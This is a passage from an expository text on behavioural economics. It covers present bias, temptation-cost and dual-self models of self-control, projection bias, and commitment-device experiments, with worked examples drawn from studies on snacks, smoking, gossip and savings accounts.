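Their first example is an experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, in which about half the participants chose a healthy snack a week ahead but only about a fifth did so on the day. Suppose a person prefers the unhealthy snack by 1 unit of utility on 80% of days, but feels gorged on the other 20% and prefers the healthy one by 5. If they must choose before knowing which kind of day it will be, the healthy snack is better on average by 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2. This person plans to eat the healthy snack to avoid being stuck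 with the unhealthy one when gorged, and switches 80% of the time without any present bias.

The same thing can happen with work. Suppose a time-consistent worker has 50 tasks to divide between two weeks, and the unpleasantness of each week's work is proportional to the square of the number of tasks. The worker expects the weeks to be equally hard and plans 25 tasks for each. In the first week, the worker learns whether the second week's work will be 0.4 or 1.6 times as unpleasant as usual, with each equally likely. The worker now does 14.3 tasks in the first week if the second will be easier and 30.8 if it will be harder. The average is 22.5, which is 10% below the plan and about the drop that the effort experiments found. If the surprise were about the first week instead, the average would rise to 27.5, which could hide a real present bias.

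Strack and Taubinsky show how much depends on such assumptions, using hypothetical data in which people plan to do half the work on the first date and then do 45% of it on average. Under different assumptions about what people learn and how quickly effort becomes unpleasant, the β that exactly fits these data ranges from 0.15 to 8.17. They also prove that, for choices along a single scale such as a number of tasks, changes of plan can rule out time consistency only in a case that experiments rarely find, where people prefer one option to another in advance and then, without exception, prefer the other when the time comes.

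Demand for commitment can help separate the explanations. Someone who revises plans only because of useful news would want to stay free to revise, so paying to give up that freedom counts against the news explanation. In week 4, Augenblick and colleagues let their students raise the chance of having to follow their advance schedule from 10% to 90%. When this was free, 59% accepted. Those students had earlier cut their immediate work by 3.6 tasks on average, compared with 0.9 among those who declined. News alone doesn't easily explain why the students who had revised more were more willing to give up revising. But 91% preferred flexibility once commitment cost 25 cents, and some of the free choices may have been noise. Strack and Taubinsky add that accepting commitment can rule out time consistency but is too coarse a measure to estimate β.

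A better test is to ask people how much pay they would need to do the work. Suppose a task is equally likely to fall on an easy day, when it is as unpleasant as losing 10 pence, or a hard day, when it is as unpleasant as losing 30 pence, and the pay always arrives much later. In advance, a person with a β of 0.83 would do the task for 20 pence, because β applies equally to the work and the pay. On the day, β applies only to the pay, so they would want about 12 pence or 36 pence. The average is 24 pence, and 20 divided by 24 gives the β of 0.83. The surprise of an easy or hard day cancels out in the average because it affects the unpleasantness of the work but not the value of later money. Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that time inconsistency can be identified when people can price the options in this way. They consider the necessary conditions plausible in Augenblick and Rabin's experiment,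 which makes its β of 0.83 more credible than an estimate based only on changes of schedule.

Even so, surprises appear to matter a great deal. If stable differences in present bias caused the revisions, the same people should revise by similar amounts each time, but Strack and Taubinsky find that stable differences explain only a small fraction of the variation. People can also be systematically wrong about the future, for example by expecting more free time next week than they will have. Breig, Gibson and Shrader, in *Why Do We Procrastinate?*, tested this by telling participants about their own past choices, since optimism and present bias predict different responses to that information. Their results rule out present bias as the only cause of the inconsistency and are compatible with optimism.

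### Difficulty in valuing delayed rewards

People may also misjudge what a delayed reward is worth to them. Suppose someone discounts at a steady 2% a month, so that 100 dollars is worth 98 if it comes in one month and about 78 if it comes in twelve. They find the calculation hard and settle halfway between the right answer and a vague guess of 70, so they value the two payments at 84 and 74. Their valuation falls by 16% for the first month of delay and by about 1% for each of the next eleven, which looks like hyperbolic discounting. They would wait a month for an extra 5% if both payments were almost a year away, but not if one were available today, so asking them again later would produce a reversal here too.

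*Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2024) reports three findings that support this kind of explanation for choices over money. The hyperbolic pattern is strongest among people who choose inconsistently and are unsure of their answers. It becomes stronger when the experimenters make the problem more complicated. It also appears, almost unchanged, when people value a prize that shrinks by repeated discounting but is paid immediately, which impatience can't explain. *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, by Enke and Graeber, found that people who worried about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Someone who takes such advice may be correcting an error, in which case their first answer is poor evidence of what they want.

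This explanation fits the money questionnaires better than the effort experiments. If difficulty in valuing delays fully explained the inconsistency, Augenblick and colleagues' students should have been about as inconsistent over money as over work, but they were much less inconsistent over money. Difficulty should also distort comparisons between two future dates, whereas Augenblick and Rabin's participants wanted less work in the present than on any future date, which is the drop that present bias predicts.

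### How large the gap is

In the effort experiments, the gap between planned and immediate work was roughly 10%, or 14% in Cerrone and colleagues' sample. A bias of this size overturns only some plans. If a task takes effort first and brings a benefit later, and ordinary discounting is negligible, a person plans to do it whenever the benefit exceeds the effort. They abandon the plan only if the benefit is also less than 1/β times the effort. With a β of 0.83, they abandon tasks whose benefits are up to 20% larger than the effort, and with a β of 0.75, up to 33%. In the earlier gym example, exercising brought a benefit of 30 for an effort of 16, so a member with either β would go. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed that small biases can still do serious harm when a naive person can put off a task repeatedly.

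The estimates of foresight are much further apart. Augenblick and Rabin's lower estimates imply that participants foresaw dropping one or two of every ten tasks they later dropped, while Cerrone and colleagues' figures imply about seven. If the lower estimates are right, most people who would benefit from a commitment device see little reason to want one.

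## Temptation-cost and dual-self models

In the models described so far, a person pays for a commitment device only if they expect to lapse without it. But people who expect to resist a temptation may also want it removed, because resisting can be unpleasant. A former smoker who hasn't smoked for a year may still prefer a café where nobody else does. Two families of models allow for this. Temptation-cost models describe a single person who suffers from having a tempting option available. Dual-self models divide the person into a patient part and an impulsive part, and assume that the patient part needs effort to stay in control or may lose it. Both are alternatives to quasi-hyperbolic discounting as explanations of the same reversals.

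### Choosing a menu before choosing a meal

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who decides in the morning where to eat lunch. The person isn't hungry yet and prefers a vegetarian dish to a hamburger, but expects to crave the hamburger by lunchtime. They first choose a menu, meaning the set of dishes that will be available, and at lunchtime they choose a dish from it. Gul and Pesendorfer try to infer the person's preferences from how the person ranks the menus.

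In standard theory, a menu is as good as its best dish, so adding a worse dish changes nothing. Gul and Pesendorfer replace this with a weaker axiom called set betweenness. If menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the menu that combines them is no better than A and no worse than B. Adding a hamburger can make a vegetarian menu worse, but not worse than a menu with only the hamburger. The axiom holds if dishes that the person doesn't choose can only make a menu worse, and if only the most tempting dish on the menu does so.

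Together with versions of the usual axioms of expected utility, set betweenness implies that the person ranks menus as if each menu A had the value

U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max[v(y)],

where x and y each range over all the dishes on the menu. The number u is a dish's commitment utility, its value to the person when nothing else is available. The number v measures how tempting the dish is. At lunchtime the person chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The temptation cost is the v of the most tempting dish minus the v of the dish they choose.

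Suppose a salad has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and a burger has a u of 6. The table shows the value of each menu when the burger's v is 3 and when it is 5.

| Menu | Burger's v is 3 | Burger's v is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 − 0 = 10 |
| Salad and burger | 10 + 0 − 3 = 7, eats the salad | 6 + 5 − 5 = 6, eats the burger |
| Burger only | 6 + 3 − 3 = 6 | 6 + 5 − 5 = 6 |

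When the burger's v is 3, the person eats salad whether or not the burger is available. A record of their lunches would show that they choose salad over burgers, but not that resisting the burger makes them 3 units worse off each time. Only their choice of restaurant shows that loss, since they would give up as much as 3 units to eat where there are no burgers. Similarly, the former smoker might benefit from a smoking ban even if it didn't change how much they smoked.

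When the burger's v is 5, the person chooses the burger, because its u + v is 11 and the salad's is 10. Once both dishes are available, this is their best choice, since the burger leaves them with 11 − 5 = 6 and the salad would leave them with 10 − 5 = 5. A friend could raise the person's welfare to 10 by steering them to a salad bar in the morning, but would lower it to 5 by talking them into the salad while the burger was still on offer.

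The person makes the same judgements in the morning and at lunchtime, so their preferences don't reverse. They choose the salad bar in the morning, yet would eat the burger at lunchtime if they ended up somewhere that served both. This looks like a reversal if an observer records only the dishes, but the morning choice was for a salad with no burger to resist, and that option is gone by lunchtime. Inferring endorsement from commitment requires the earlier and later choices to concern the same options, and in this model they don't. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002), in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, argue that a time-consistent model of this kind can account for the reversals that led economists to propose time inconsistency.

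If resisting becomes too hard, the person always takes the most tempting option, so in advance they judge each menu by the u of that option. Gul and Pesendorfer show that such a person behaves exactly as Strotz's time-inconsistent agent would. The two accounts still differ about whether removing the burger makes the person better off. It can't be a clear improvement in Strotz's account, where the morning and lunchtime selves have conflicting preferences and the lunchtime self wanted the burger, but it is a clear gain in Gul and Pesendorfer's, where there is one person with one set of preferences.

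When people can resist temptation, quasi-hyperbolic and temptation-cost models can also predict different behaviour. Bryan and colleagues describe a worker who can save at a positive interest rate and is offered a pension scheme that would set aside a small part of next year's wages at no interest. A quasi-hyperbolic worker who would save more than that amount anyway turns the scheme down, because they would save less themselves and lose the interest. A worker with temptation costs may join, because they would have less money in hand to tempt them.

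Set betweenness excludes some familiar attitudes. A diner who would feel guilty about ordering a burger when they could have had salad might prefer a menu with only burgers to a menu with both. A diner who doesn't yet know what they will feel like eating might prefer the menu with both to either single-item menu. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) argue that the axiom is too restrictive even as an account of temptation. The model also assumes that people correctly predict their choices, so it can't describe someone who expects to resist and then gives in.

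### The planner and the doer

The economist Richard Thaler once removed a bowl of cashews at a dinner party. The guests were pleased, he explains in an article for Chicago Booth, because they had worried they would eat too many if the nuts stayed within reach. Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, explain such behaviour by treating a person as an organisation. A far-sighted planner cares about the person's whole life, while a short-sighted doer cares only about the present. Their conflict resembles the one between a firm's owners and its managers, and people can use the same remedies as firms. Owners may, for example, limit what managers can spend or change how they pay them.

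Thaler and Shefrin applied their model to saving. Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, developed a more general version with one long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. Both kinds of self enjoy the same things in the present, but only the long-run self cares about the future. In each period, the long-run self decides how far to change the short-run self's preferences, at a cost to both selves. The short-run self then does whatever it now prefers. Because the long-run self can predict this response, Fudenberg and Levine can treat the game as the decision problem of one person who maximises enjoyment over time, minus the cost of self-control.

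The model can reproduce the earlier reversal between 100 dollars and 110 dollars a day later. Suppose self-control costs one fifth of the immediate enjoyment a person gives up, a dollar is worth one unit of enjoyment when they receive it, and the long-run self doesn't discount over such short periods. Waiting until tomorrow is worth 110 − 20 = 90, so the person takes the 100 dollars. When both payments are a month away, there is no immediate enjoyment to give up, so the person chooses the 110 dollars. If they can choose again on the thirtieth day, they take the 100. The long-run self would prefer the larger payment throughout if self-control were free, but on the day the extra 10 units of enjoyment are less than the 20 units that self-control costs.

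This also explains why commitment can take almost no effort: the short-run self doesn't care which options will be available later, so it doesn't resist when the long-run self restricts them. Fudenberg and Levine apply this to money in a bank. In their model, people who must decide how much to withdraw before they are in a position to spend it save as much as they would if self-control took no effort, but they save less if they have all their wealth to hand. They also spend all of a small, unexpected cash windfall. An observer would therefore infer different levels of patience from people's use of cash and from their withdrawals.

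In the simplest version of the model, the cost of self-control is proportional to the enjoyment forgone, and the results agree with Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms. Fudenberg and Levine think the cost rises more than proportionally, because experiments have found that people resist temptation less well when another mental task is occupying them. Such a cost can make the choice between two dishes depend on whether a third is on the menu. Suppose fruit, sorbet and cake have overall values of 10, 7 and 4 and give immediate pleasures of 0, 2 and 4, and that the cost is half the square of the pleasure forgone. With only fruit and sorbet on the menu, the fruit is worth 10 − 2 = 8 after subtracting the self-control cost and the sorbet is worth 7, so the person chooses fruit. If cake is added, the fruit is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the sorbet 7 − 2 = 5 and the cake 4, so they choose sorbet. This violates the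 weak axiom of revealed preference, although the person's overall values for the dishes haven't changed.

The model's predictions can also depend on how a theorist divides time into periods. In *Timing and Self-Control*, Fudenberg and Levine (2012) show that if the short-run self cares only about the current period, adding periods in which nobody acts can change the results too much. They solve this problem by giving the short-run self some concern for the future.

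### Cues that take control

In 2004 the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a model of addiction in which, as Bryan and colleagues describe it, chance determines whether the long-run or the short-run self is fully in control. Cues associated with the drug, such as a particular bar, make the short-run self more likely to take over. Once that happens, the person uses the drug regardless of what they would otherwise have chosen. Bernheim and Rangel regard such use as a mistake.

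Suppose a smoker who has quit values an evening in a bar at 4, and the harm from a cigarette at 10. If the chance that a cue makes them smoke is 60% in the bar and 10% at home, the bar is worth 4 − 6 = −2 and staying at home is worth −1. They stay at home, although they would enjoy the bar and don't want to smoke there. If they went and a cue took effect, they would smoke whether the harm was 10 or 100. Their decision to avoid the bar is therefore much better evidence of how much they value smoking and their health than the cigarette, which reveals little about either.

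The model also suggests a different kind of commitment device. Bryan and colleagues give the example of a shopper who overspends in malls. Committing to save a fixed amount could leave the shopper short of money if their income fell, whereas committing to stay away from the mall avoids the cues and leaves them free to spend on what they need.

### How the models differ

The choice between these models matters when inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. In recommender systems, for example, *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025) gives each item one score for its value to the user and another for how tempting it is. The table compares the models on what an observer would need to know.

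| Model | Do preferences reverse? | Why want commitment? | Is giving in an error? | What is the person's good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-hyperbolic discounting | Yes, when the future becomes the present | To prevent a lapse | Only by an added standard, such as the long-run criterion | Undetermined without such a standard |
| Gul and Pesendorfer | No | To prevent giving in, or to avoid the cost of resisting | No, it is the best choice from that menu | Commitment utility minus the temptation cost |
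| Fudenberg and Levine | The long-run self's do not, though choices may | To control later selves more cheaply | No, the long-run self judges that control costs too much | The long-run self's utility, including the cost of control |
| Bernheim and Rangel | No, but cues can override them | To avoid cues or limit what happens after them | Yes, when a cue causes it | What the person prefers when cues are not in control |

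The table leaves out Thaler and Shefrin's planner and doer because Fudenberg and Levine's model gives much the same answers. Bryan and colleagues count a clear standard of welfare, the long-run self's preferences, as an advantage of dual-self models. But using this standard assumes that the long-run self's preferences should determine welfare. That assumption is easier to accept in Fudenberg and Levine's model than in some others, because the long-run self has the same tastes as the short-run selves and cares about their future enjoyment.

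Menu rankings aren't always enough to tell the models apart. In the salad example, the three menus were worth 10, 7 and 6 to a person who always resisted the burger at a cost of 3. A second person might resist at no cost on one day in four and give in on the other three. For them, the menu with both dishes is worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7, so they value all three menus as the first person does. The economists Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved a general version of this result in 2012. To distinguish the two people, an observer needs to know what they expect to do and what they actually do when both dishes are available.

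### Temptation by gossip

In *Eliciting temptation and self-control through menu choices*, Toussaert (2018) collected all this information in an experiment with 120 participants at New York University. Each participant first wrote down a strange or incredible event from their own life. An assistant chose the most entertaining story, and the experimenter looked at it in front of the group and expressed surprise. The participants then had to watch a four-digit number that changed every second for up to an hour. At five random times, they had to report the last number they had seen, and each correct answer earned $2. Anyone who read the story could earn money from only four of the five answers.

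Before the task, participants ranked three menus: no access to the story, guaranteed access, and a free choice during the task. They said how much money or extra work they would give up to get a higher-ranked menu. They also estimated how likely they were to read the story if given the choice, and could earn $2 by correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do. The computer then gave each participant the free choice with probability one half, regardless of their ranking, and otherwise made higher-ranked menus more likely. Toussaert could therefore observe people who had wanted no access to the story but had to resist it anyway.

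The table shows how participants ranked the menus. In the last column, two menus count as equal if the participant would give up nothing to get one instead of the other, and as different otherwise.

| Ranking | What it suggests | Ranking alone | Adjusted for willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access, then free choice, then guaranteed access | Resisting is possible but costly | 36% | 23% |
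| No access, then free choice and guaranteed access tied | The person expects to give in | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| No access and free choice tied, then guaranteed access | The story isn't tempting | 9% | 30% |
| Free choice alone in first place | Flexibility is valuable | 34% | about 17% |
| No access, then guaranteed access, then free choice | Having the choice brings guilt | 7% | 8% |
| Any other ranking | – | 12% | about 19% |

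There are 13 possible rankings, so if people had answered at random, about 8% would have given each one. The ranking that suggests costly self-control was much more common than that, and the one that standard models of sophisticated present bias predict was less common.

Of the 43 people whose initial ranking suggested costly self-control, only one guessed that someone like them would read the story. Twenty-seven of the 43 received the free choice, and only one read it. Of the 60 other participants with a free choice, 15 read it. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the 43 wanted no access because they often gave in.

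A small chance of giving in might still explain how little these 43 people would pay on average, but temptation costs better explain which of them offered more. They would give up 14 cents on average to replace the free choice with no access, which equals the expected loss from a 7% chance of losing 2 dollars. But if they were paying to avoid that loss, those who thought they might read the story should have offered more, and they didn't. Those who were curious about the story offered 20 cents on average, compared with 7 cents for the others, although the group was small.

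Toussaert also looked for the temptation cost itself in participants' performance on the task. Among participants without access to the story, 52% answered all five prompts correctly, compared with 32% of those with a free choice. The gap was still about 19 percentage points after adjusting for how people had ranked the menus, but the statistical evidence for it was weak. If the effect is real, people may have been paying partly for better concentration on the task.

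The experiment can't show how common present bias is elsewhere. Participants ranked the menus and did the task within two hours, which left little time for their preferences to change, and the story was the only distraction available. Reading it also had an obvious drawback. Toussaert found a similar mix of rankings when people in a weight-loss challenge ranked menus of lunches, but couldn't observe what they ate. An experiment by Mark Dean and John McNeill, in which people chose between menus of work contracts, found no evidence that anyone wanted commitment.

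## Predicting one's own future preferences

To decide whether a day without cigarettes is worth it, a smoker has to predict how the day will feel. The models described so far allow for people misjudging how strongly they will favour the present, but mostly assume that people know what their later options will be like. People often don't know this, especially if they plan in one bodily or emotional state and act in another. A reflective preference requires informed consideration, and a calm person with plenty of time to think may still be badly informed about craving.

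### Hot and cold states

Loewenstein (1996), in *Out of Control*, groups hunger, thirst, pain, craving, anger and similar states as visceral factors. These states feel good or bad in themselves and also change how much a person wants particular things. Loewenstein argues that they have a disproportionate effect on people while they last, and that people give too little weight to the ones they will experience later.

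Psychologists call the resulting errors hot-cold empathy gaps, because they resemble the difficulty of imagining someone else's feelings. People in a calm, or cold, state underestimate how strongly a hot state will influence them. After a huge dinner, for example, they may say they will skip breakfast. People in a hot state underestimate how much their desires will change when the state passes, so hungry diners order more than they can eat.

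Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, describe an experiment by Loewenstein and others in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the questions were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who chose after the questions had made them curious. Christensen-Szalanski, in a study Loewenstein discusses, asked pregnant women whether they wanted anaesthesia during childbirth. A majority wanted to avoid it, but most changed their minds after labour began. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so remembering an earlier labour was apparently not enough for them to predict how the pain would affect them.

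A change of mind doesn't show which choice was the mistake. The women may have underestimated the pain, or the pain may have made them give up something that mattered more to them. Predictions are easier to check when they are amounts of money. The University of Pittsburgh's *Trouble Quitting* reports an experiment in which smokers predicted how much money they would need to put off smoking for five minutes at a later session. Nearly half of those who weren't craving a cigarette when they made the prediction later asked for more than they had predicted, compared with a quarter of those who were.

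### A formula for projection bias

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, extend the idea from hot and cold states to any change in taste, including getting used to a higher income or a chronic illness. They argue that people understand in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate by how much, an error they call projection bias.

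Let u(c, s) be the utility a person gets from consuming c in state s. Someone who is now in state s′ predicts this utility as

(1 − α) × u(c, s) + α × u(c, s′),

where α (alpha) is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0, the prediction is correct. If α is 1, the person expects to want in the future exactly what they want now.

Suppose a snack is worth 10 to someone who is hungry and 2 to someone who is sated, and α, the weight a prediction gives to the current valuation, is 0.5. A hungry shopper buying a snack to eat after dinner predicts that it will be worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 10 = 6. At a price of 4 they buy it, expecting to gain 2, but lose 2. With these values, any α above 0.25 leads to the same mistake. A sated shopper buying a snack for when they will be hungry also predicts 6, so they refuse to pay 7 for a snack that would be worth 10 to them.

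These two errors don't necessarily cancel out. Loewenstein and colleagues show that people who can buy a durable good on any of several days will tend to buy too much. Suppose an exercise bike costs 100 and lasts 50 days, and its owner would value it at 1.5 a day on average, or 75 in total. On a day of unusual enthusiasm, when using the bike would be worth 3, a shopper with an α of 0.5 predicts an average of 2.25 a day, or 112.5 in total, and buys it. On a dull day the shopper would undervalue the bike but could still buy it later, whereas a purchase is harder to reverse.

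For simplicity, the formula assumes that people foresee the state they will be in and misjudge only its effect on their tastes. It also uses the same α for every kind of state, although someone might predict the effects of thirst well and those of addiction badly. Finally, it assumes that people don't notice their error as they make it. Loewenstein and colleagues accept that people may still know they are prone to it, as the advice never to shop on an empty stomach suggests.

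### Snacks, winter clothes and medication

Read and van Leeuwen tested these predictions at workplaces in Amsterdam. They offered employees a free snack to eat a week later, either fruit or something less healthy, such as a chocolate bar or crisps. Some employees chose just after lunch, when most people are sated, and others late in the afternoon, when most are hungry. Read and van Leeuwen told them which of these times the snack would arrive. When they returned, they let everyone choose again. The table gives the results for 200 people, 50 in each group. The last two columns show what share of those who first chose each kind of snack switched to the other.

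| When choosing in advance | When eating | Chose an unhealthy snack in advance | Later switched from healthy to unhealthy | Later switched from unhealthy to healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 82% | 5% |
| Sated | Hungry | 56% | 82% | 7% |
| Hungry | Sated | 42% | 69% | 0% |
| Sated | Sated | 26% | 62% | 8% |

The 42% should perhaps be 44%, since 22 of the 50 people in that group first chose an unhealthy snack.

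People who were hungry when they chose a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often, although their current hunger should have been irrelevant. The unhealthy share was 22 percentage points higher among those who would be hungry when they ate and 16 points higher among those who would be sated. People only partly accounted for their future state. If those who were in the same state both times predicted correctly, going from sated to hungry should raise the share by 52 points, from 26% to 78%. Sated people choosing for a time when they would be hungry shifted by only 30 points, which corresponds to an α of about 0.4. Hungry people choosing for a time when they would be sated shifted by 36 points, which gives about 0.3. These values are rough because shares of people are not utilities. Read and van Leeuwen also used the time of day as a proxy for hunger instead of measuring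 it, so end-of-day tiredness could have contributed.

Mail-order purchases provide non-experimental evidence. *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang, 2007) estimates that customers are 3.95 percent more likely to return a cold-weather item if the temperature on the day they ordered it was 30°F (about 17°C) lower. If a cold day merely reminded people that they needed a coat, or gave them useful news about the winter, they would have no obvious reason to return more coats. The effect is small, but returns probably understate regret, since some customers keep things they wish they hadn't bought.

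Cold weather could also lead to hasty orders by drawing attention to winter clothes, without changing people's predictions of how much they will enjoy them. Bonan, Cattaneo and colleagues (2024) consider this kind of explanation, called salience, alongside projection bias in *Daily temperature and sales of energy-using durables*, a study of an online retailer.

In *Altered States* (2007), Gary Badger and colleagues studied heroin-dependent patients receiving buprenorphine, a maintenance drug similar to methadone, at a clinic. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, who describe an early report of the work, patients chose between an extra dose and extra cash, to be received at a visit five days later. Half chose just before taking that day's dose and half just after. Those who chose beforehand valued the later dose almost twice as highly, although the timing of the question made no difference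 to how they would feel in five days. The Psychologist reports that patients who were craving valued an extra dose they could have at once at a median of $75. Bickel, one of the researchers, told UAMS, the Arkansas medical university where he worked, that patients who expect to cope after leaving treatment may be surprised when they relapse.

Later research confirms that craving changes what such patients want at the time. *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving* (2021) found that methadone patients craved opioids more 24 hours after a dose than shortly after one. When their craving was stronger, they bid more for things they associated with drugs. The experiment didn't test whether they could predict these changes.

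### Telling projection bias from present bias

Projection bias and present bias can both make a person abandon a plan. A present-biased person may know exactly how good a cake will taste but give that pleasure extra weight once it is immediate. A person with projection bias alone weights the present and future consistently but mispredicts how good the cake will taste. In Loewenstein and colleagues' model, this person's true preferences are time-consistent, and their plans change only because their predictions were wrong. Read and van Leeuwen point out that Ulysses had no empathy gap, since he knew that the Sirens would change what he wanted.

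An inaccurate forecast could reflect either projection bias or present bias, because naive people who underestimate their own present bias also forecast badly. Researchers can learn more by varying the person's state and the delay separately. Present bias doesn't explain why current hunger would affect a choice about next week, so the differences between hungry and sated employees in Amsterdam point to projection bias. If the person is in the same state when planning and when acting, the two utilities in the projection formula are equal and the prediction is correct whatever α is, but present bias can still cause a reversal. Of the employees who were sated both times and had planned to eat fruit, 62% switched. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to present bias, although Strack and Taubinsky showed that a chance of feeling unusually full could produce a similar switch without it.

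The direction of the change also matters, because present bias favours immediate pleasure, whereas projection bias can shift choices in either direction. Employees who were hungry when they chose a snack for a time when they would be full should have overestimated their later appetite, so projection bias alone would have led them to switch to fruit. None of the 22 who had chosen an unhealthy snack did so, and most of those who had chosen fruit switched to an unhealthy snack. The attraction of the immediate treat, whatever its cause, therefore outweighed their earlier mistake about hunger.

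Loewenstein and colleagues suggest a similar test for saving. People whose wealth is rising may save less than they planned because they didn't foresee how accustomed they would become to spending more. Naive present bias has the same effect. But when wealth is falling, projection bias would lead people to save more than they planned, while present bias would still lead them to save less.

Loewenstein also disputes Christensen-Szalanski's view that hyperbolic discounting explains the reversals in the childbirth study. He argues that if it did, some women should have changed their minds as the birth approached, but none did so before labour began. This timing counts against a hyperbolic curve but not against quasi-hyperbolic discounting, under which a plan can hold until the moment of action.

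Projection bias is a weaker explanation for the results of Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment, because the students had done the same sample of work just before each choice.

States could also change the weight that people give to the future, which would make the two biases harder to separate. Loewenstein proposed that hunger makes people short-sighted about food but not about money. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting*, a 2022 review, found mixed evidence. In one experiment it covers, 13 opioid-dependent patients discounted both heroin and money more steeply during withdrawal, but another 13 had started and didn't continue. Steeper discounting can't easily explain the buprenorphine result, though, because the extra dose and the cash would arrive on the same day.

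Cues, as well as delay, affect how hard it is to wait. In Walter Mischel's experiments, children could have a better treat if they waited for the experimenter to return. They found waiting harder when either treat was in front of them, while a photograph of the treats helped them wait. Loewenstein's explanation is that real food makes children hungrier and a picture doesn't. That explanation concerns how strongly the children want the food at the time, and they could want it that strongly even if they had predicted it perfectly.

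### Binding a self one misunderstands

People who plan in advance are free of temptation, but they may also not know what the later state is like. Someone with projection bias alone would see no need for a commitment device, since they expect to keep wanting roughly what they want now. But someone who also knows that they are present-biased may pay for a device that enforces a bad plan.

Suppose a person who has just eaten is considering a day of fasting at a clinic that will lock the kitchen. The discomfort of fasting is 20 when hungry but would be only 4 if they stayed as full as they are now, and the later health benefit is 15. With an α of 0.5, the person predicts a discomfort of 12, so the fast seems worthwhile. They also know that their β is 0.5, so the benefit will count for only 7.5 on the day. They therefore expect to give in and eat, and will pay to have the kitchen locked. The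 discomfort turns out to be 20, which exceeds the benefit even at full weight. The hungry person who asks for the key is therefore right that the fast isn't worth it, even though paying for the lock looks to an observer like protecting a considered plan from temptation.

Contracts can also be misleading when people sign them during a passing enthusiasm. Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier found that health-club members on a flat monthly fee paid $17 per visit, although they could have paid $10. They suggest that members signed up partly to commit themselves to exercise. Loewenstein and colleagues add that members may have expected their enthusiasm to last, in which case the contract reflected a poor forecast rather than an attempt at self-control.

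The stakes are higher with living wills, in which people decide in advance what medical treatment they should receive if they become too ill to choose. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which 10% of healthy people said they would accept a gruelling course of chemotherapy to live three months longer, compared with 42% of cancer patients. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap raises doubt about whether healthy people can predict what they would want as patients. Asking patients once may not be enough either. In another study, 168 cancer patients in end-of-life care rated their will to live on a 100-point scale, and the ratings fluctuated by an average of 30% within 12 hours.

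A calm person may also imagine a later state as worse than it is. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who were not patients predicted that life on chronic dialysis would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Peter Ubel and colleagues sometimes narrowed such gaps by getting people to think more carefully about how they would adapt.

Experience may help people predict preferences less than one would expect. In a trading experiment that Loewenstein and colleagues describe, buyers' agents offered too little at first because they underestimated how attached owners were to their possessions. The agents raised their bids over five rounds, but started too low again when the experimenters introduced a new object of similar value.

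Some remedies work even if people can't accurately predict their future preferences. A person who never shops on an empty stomach still decides what to buy, but hunger distorts the decision less. Cooling-off laws let consumers cancel certain purchases within a few days, so someone who signed in a burst of enthusiasm can reconsider once it has passed. By contrast, the person in the locked clinic finds out how hungry they will be only when they can no longer act on it.

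## Field experiments with commitment devices

Someone who pays a clinic to lock the kitchen may want the lock, fast because of it, and still wish afterwards that they had never agreed. Each of these needs its own measurement. To test whether people want a commitment device, researchers offer it to them, preferably at a price. To test whether it changes behaviour, they make the offer to some people at random and compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who didn't. To learn whether people are glad of the device, researchers have to go back later and ask, or see whether people who have lived with it choose it again, but few trials do this.

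### From locked boxes to labelled accounts

Bryan and colleagues place commitment devices on a spectrum from hard to soft. The hardest remove an option altogether, while the softest carry only a small psychological penalty, such as feeling bad about buying shoes with money from a savings account labeled "Hawaiian Vacation." People improvise many devices themselves, such as cutting up credit cards, buying junk food in small packets, or taking a motel room for the day to write. Researchers have mostly tested more formal arrangements, such as locked accounts, deposits that people forfeit if they fail, pay that drops when a worker misses a target, binding deadlines, and daily limits on phone apps.

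Most devices still leave people some way to lapse. A locked account stops savers from taking money out but doesn't make them put any in. In the Save More Tomorrow plan, designed by Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi, American employees agree in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension, but they can cancel by completing a form. *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) reports that participants' saving rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. But these employees chose to join, so they may have been unusually ready to save more.

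### What people gave up

Accepting a free device is weak evidence of a self-control problem, since someone who expects to keep to the plan anyway loses little by accepting it. The trials differ considerably in how much participants gave up by accepting.

Ashraf and colleagues worked with Green Bank, a rural bank on the Philippine island of Mindanao. They offered 710 current or former clients an account that stayed locked until a date or balance the client had chosen, except in emergencies such as a hospital stay. It paid the same 4% interest as an ordinary account, so savers received no compensation for giving up access to their money. Even so, 202 clients (28%) opened one, and 167 of them also paid a small fee for a money box to which only the bank had the key. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions looked present-biased were about 16 percentage points more likely to open an account,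 though the statistical evidence was weak and men showed no clear link. Self-control may not have been the only motive, because a locked account also keeps money away from relatives. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin's *Household Decision Making and Savings Impacts* (2006) reports that married women who received the offer gained more say in household decisions.

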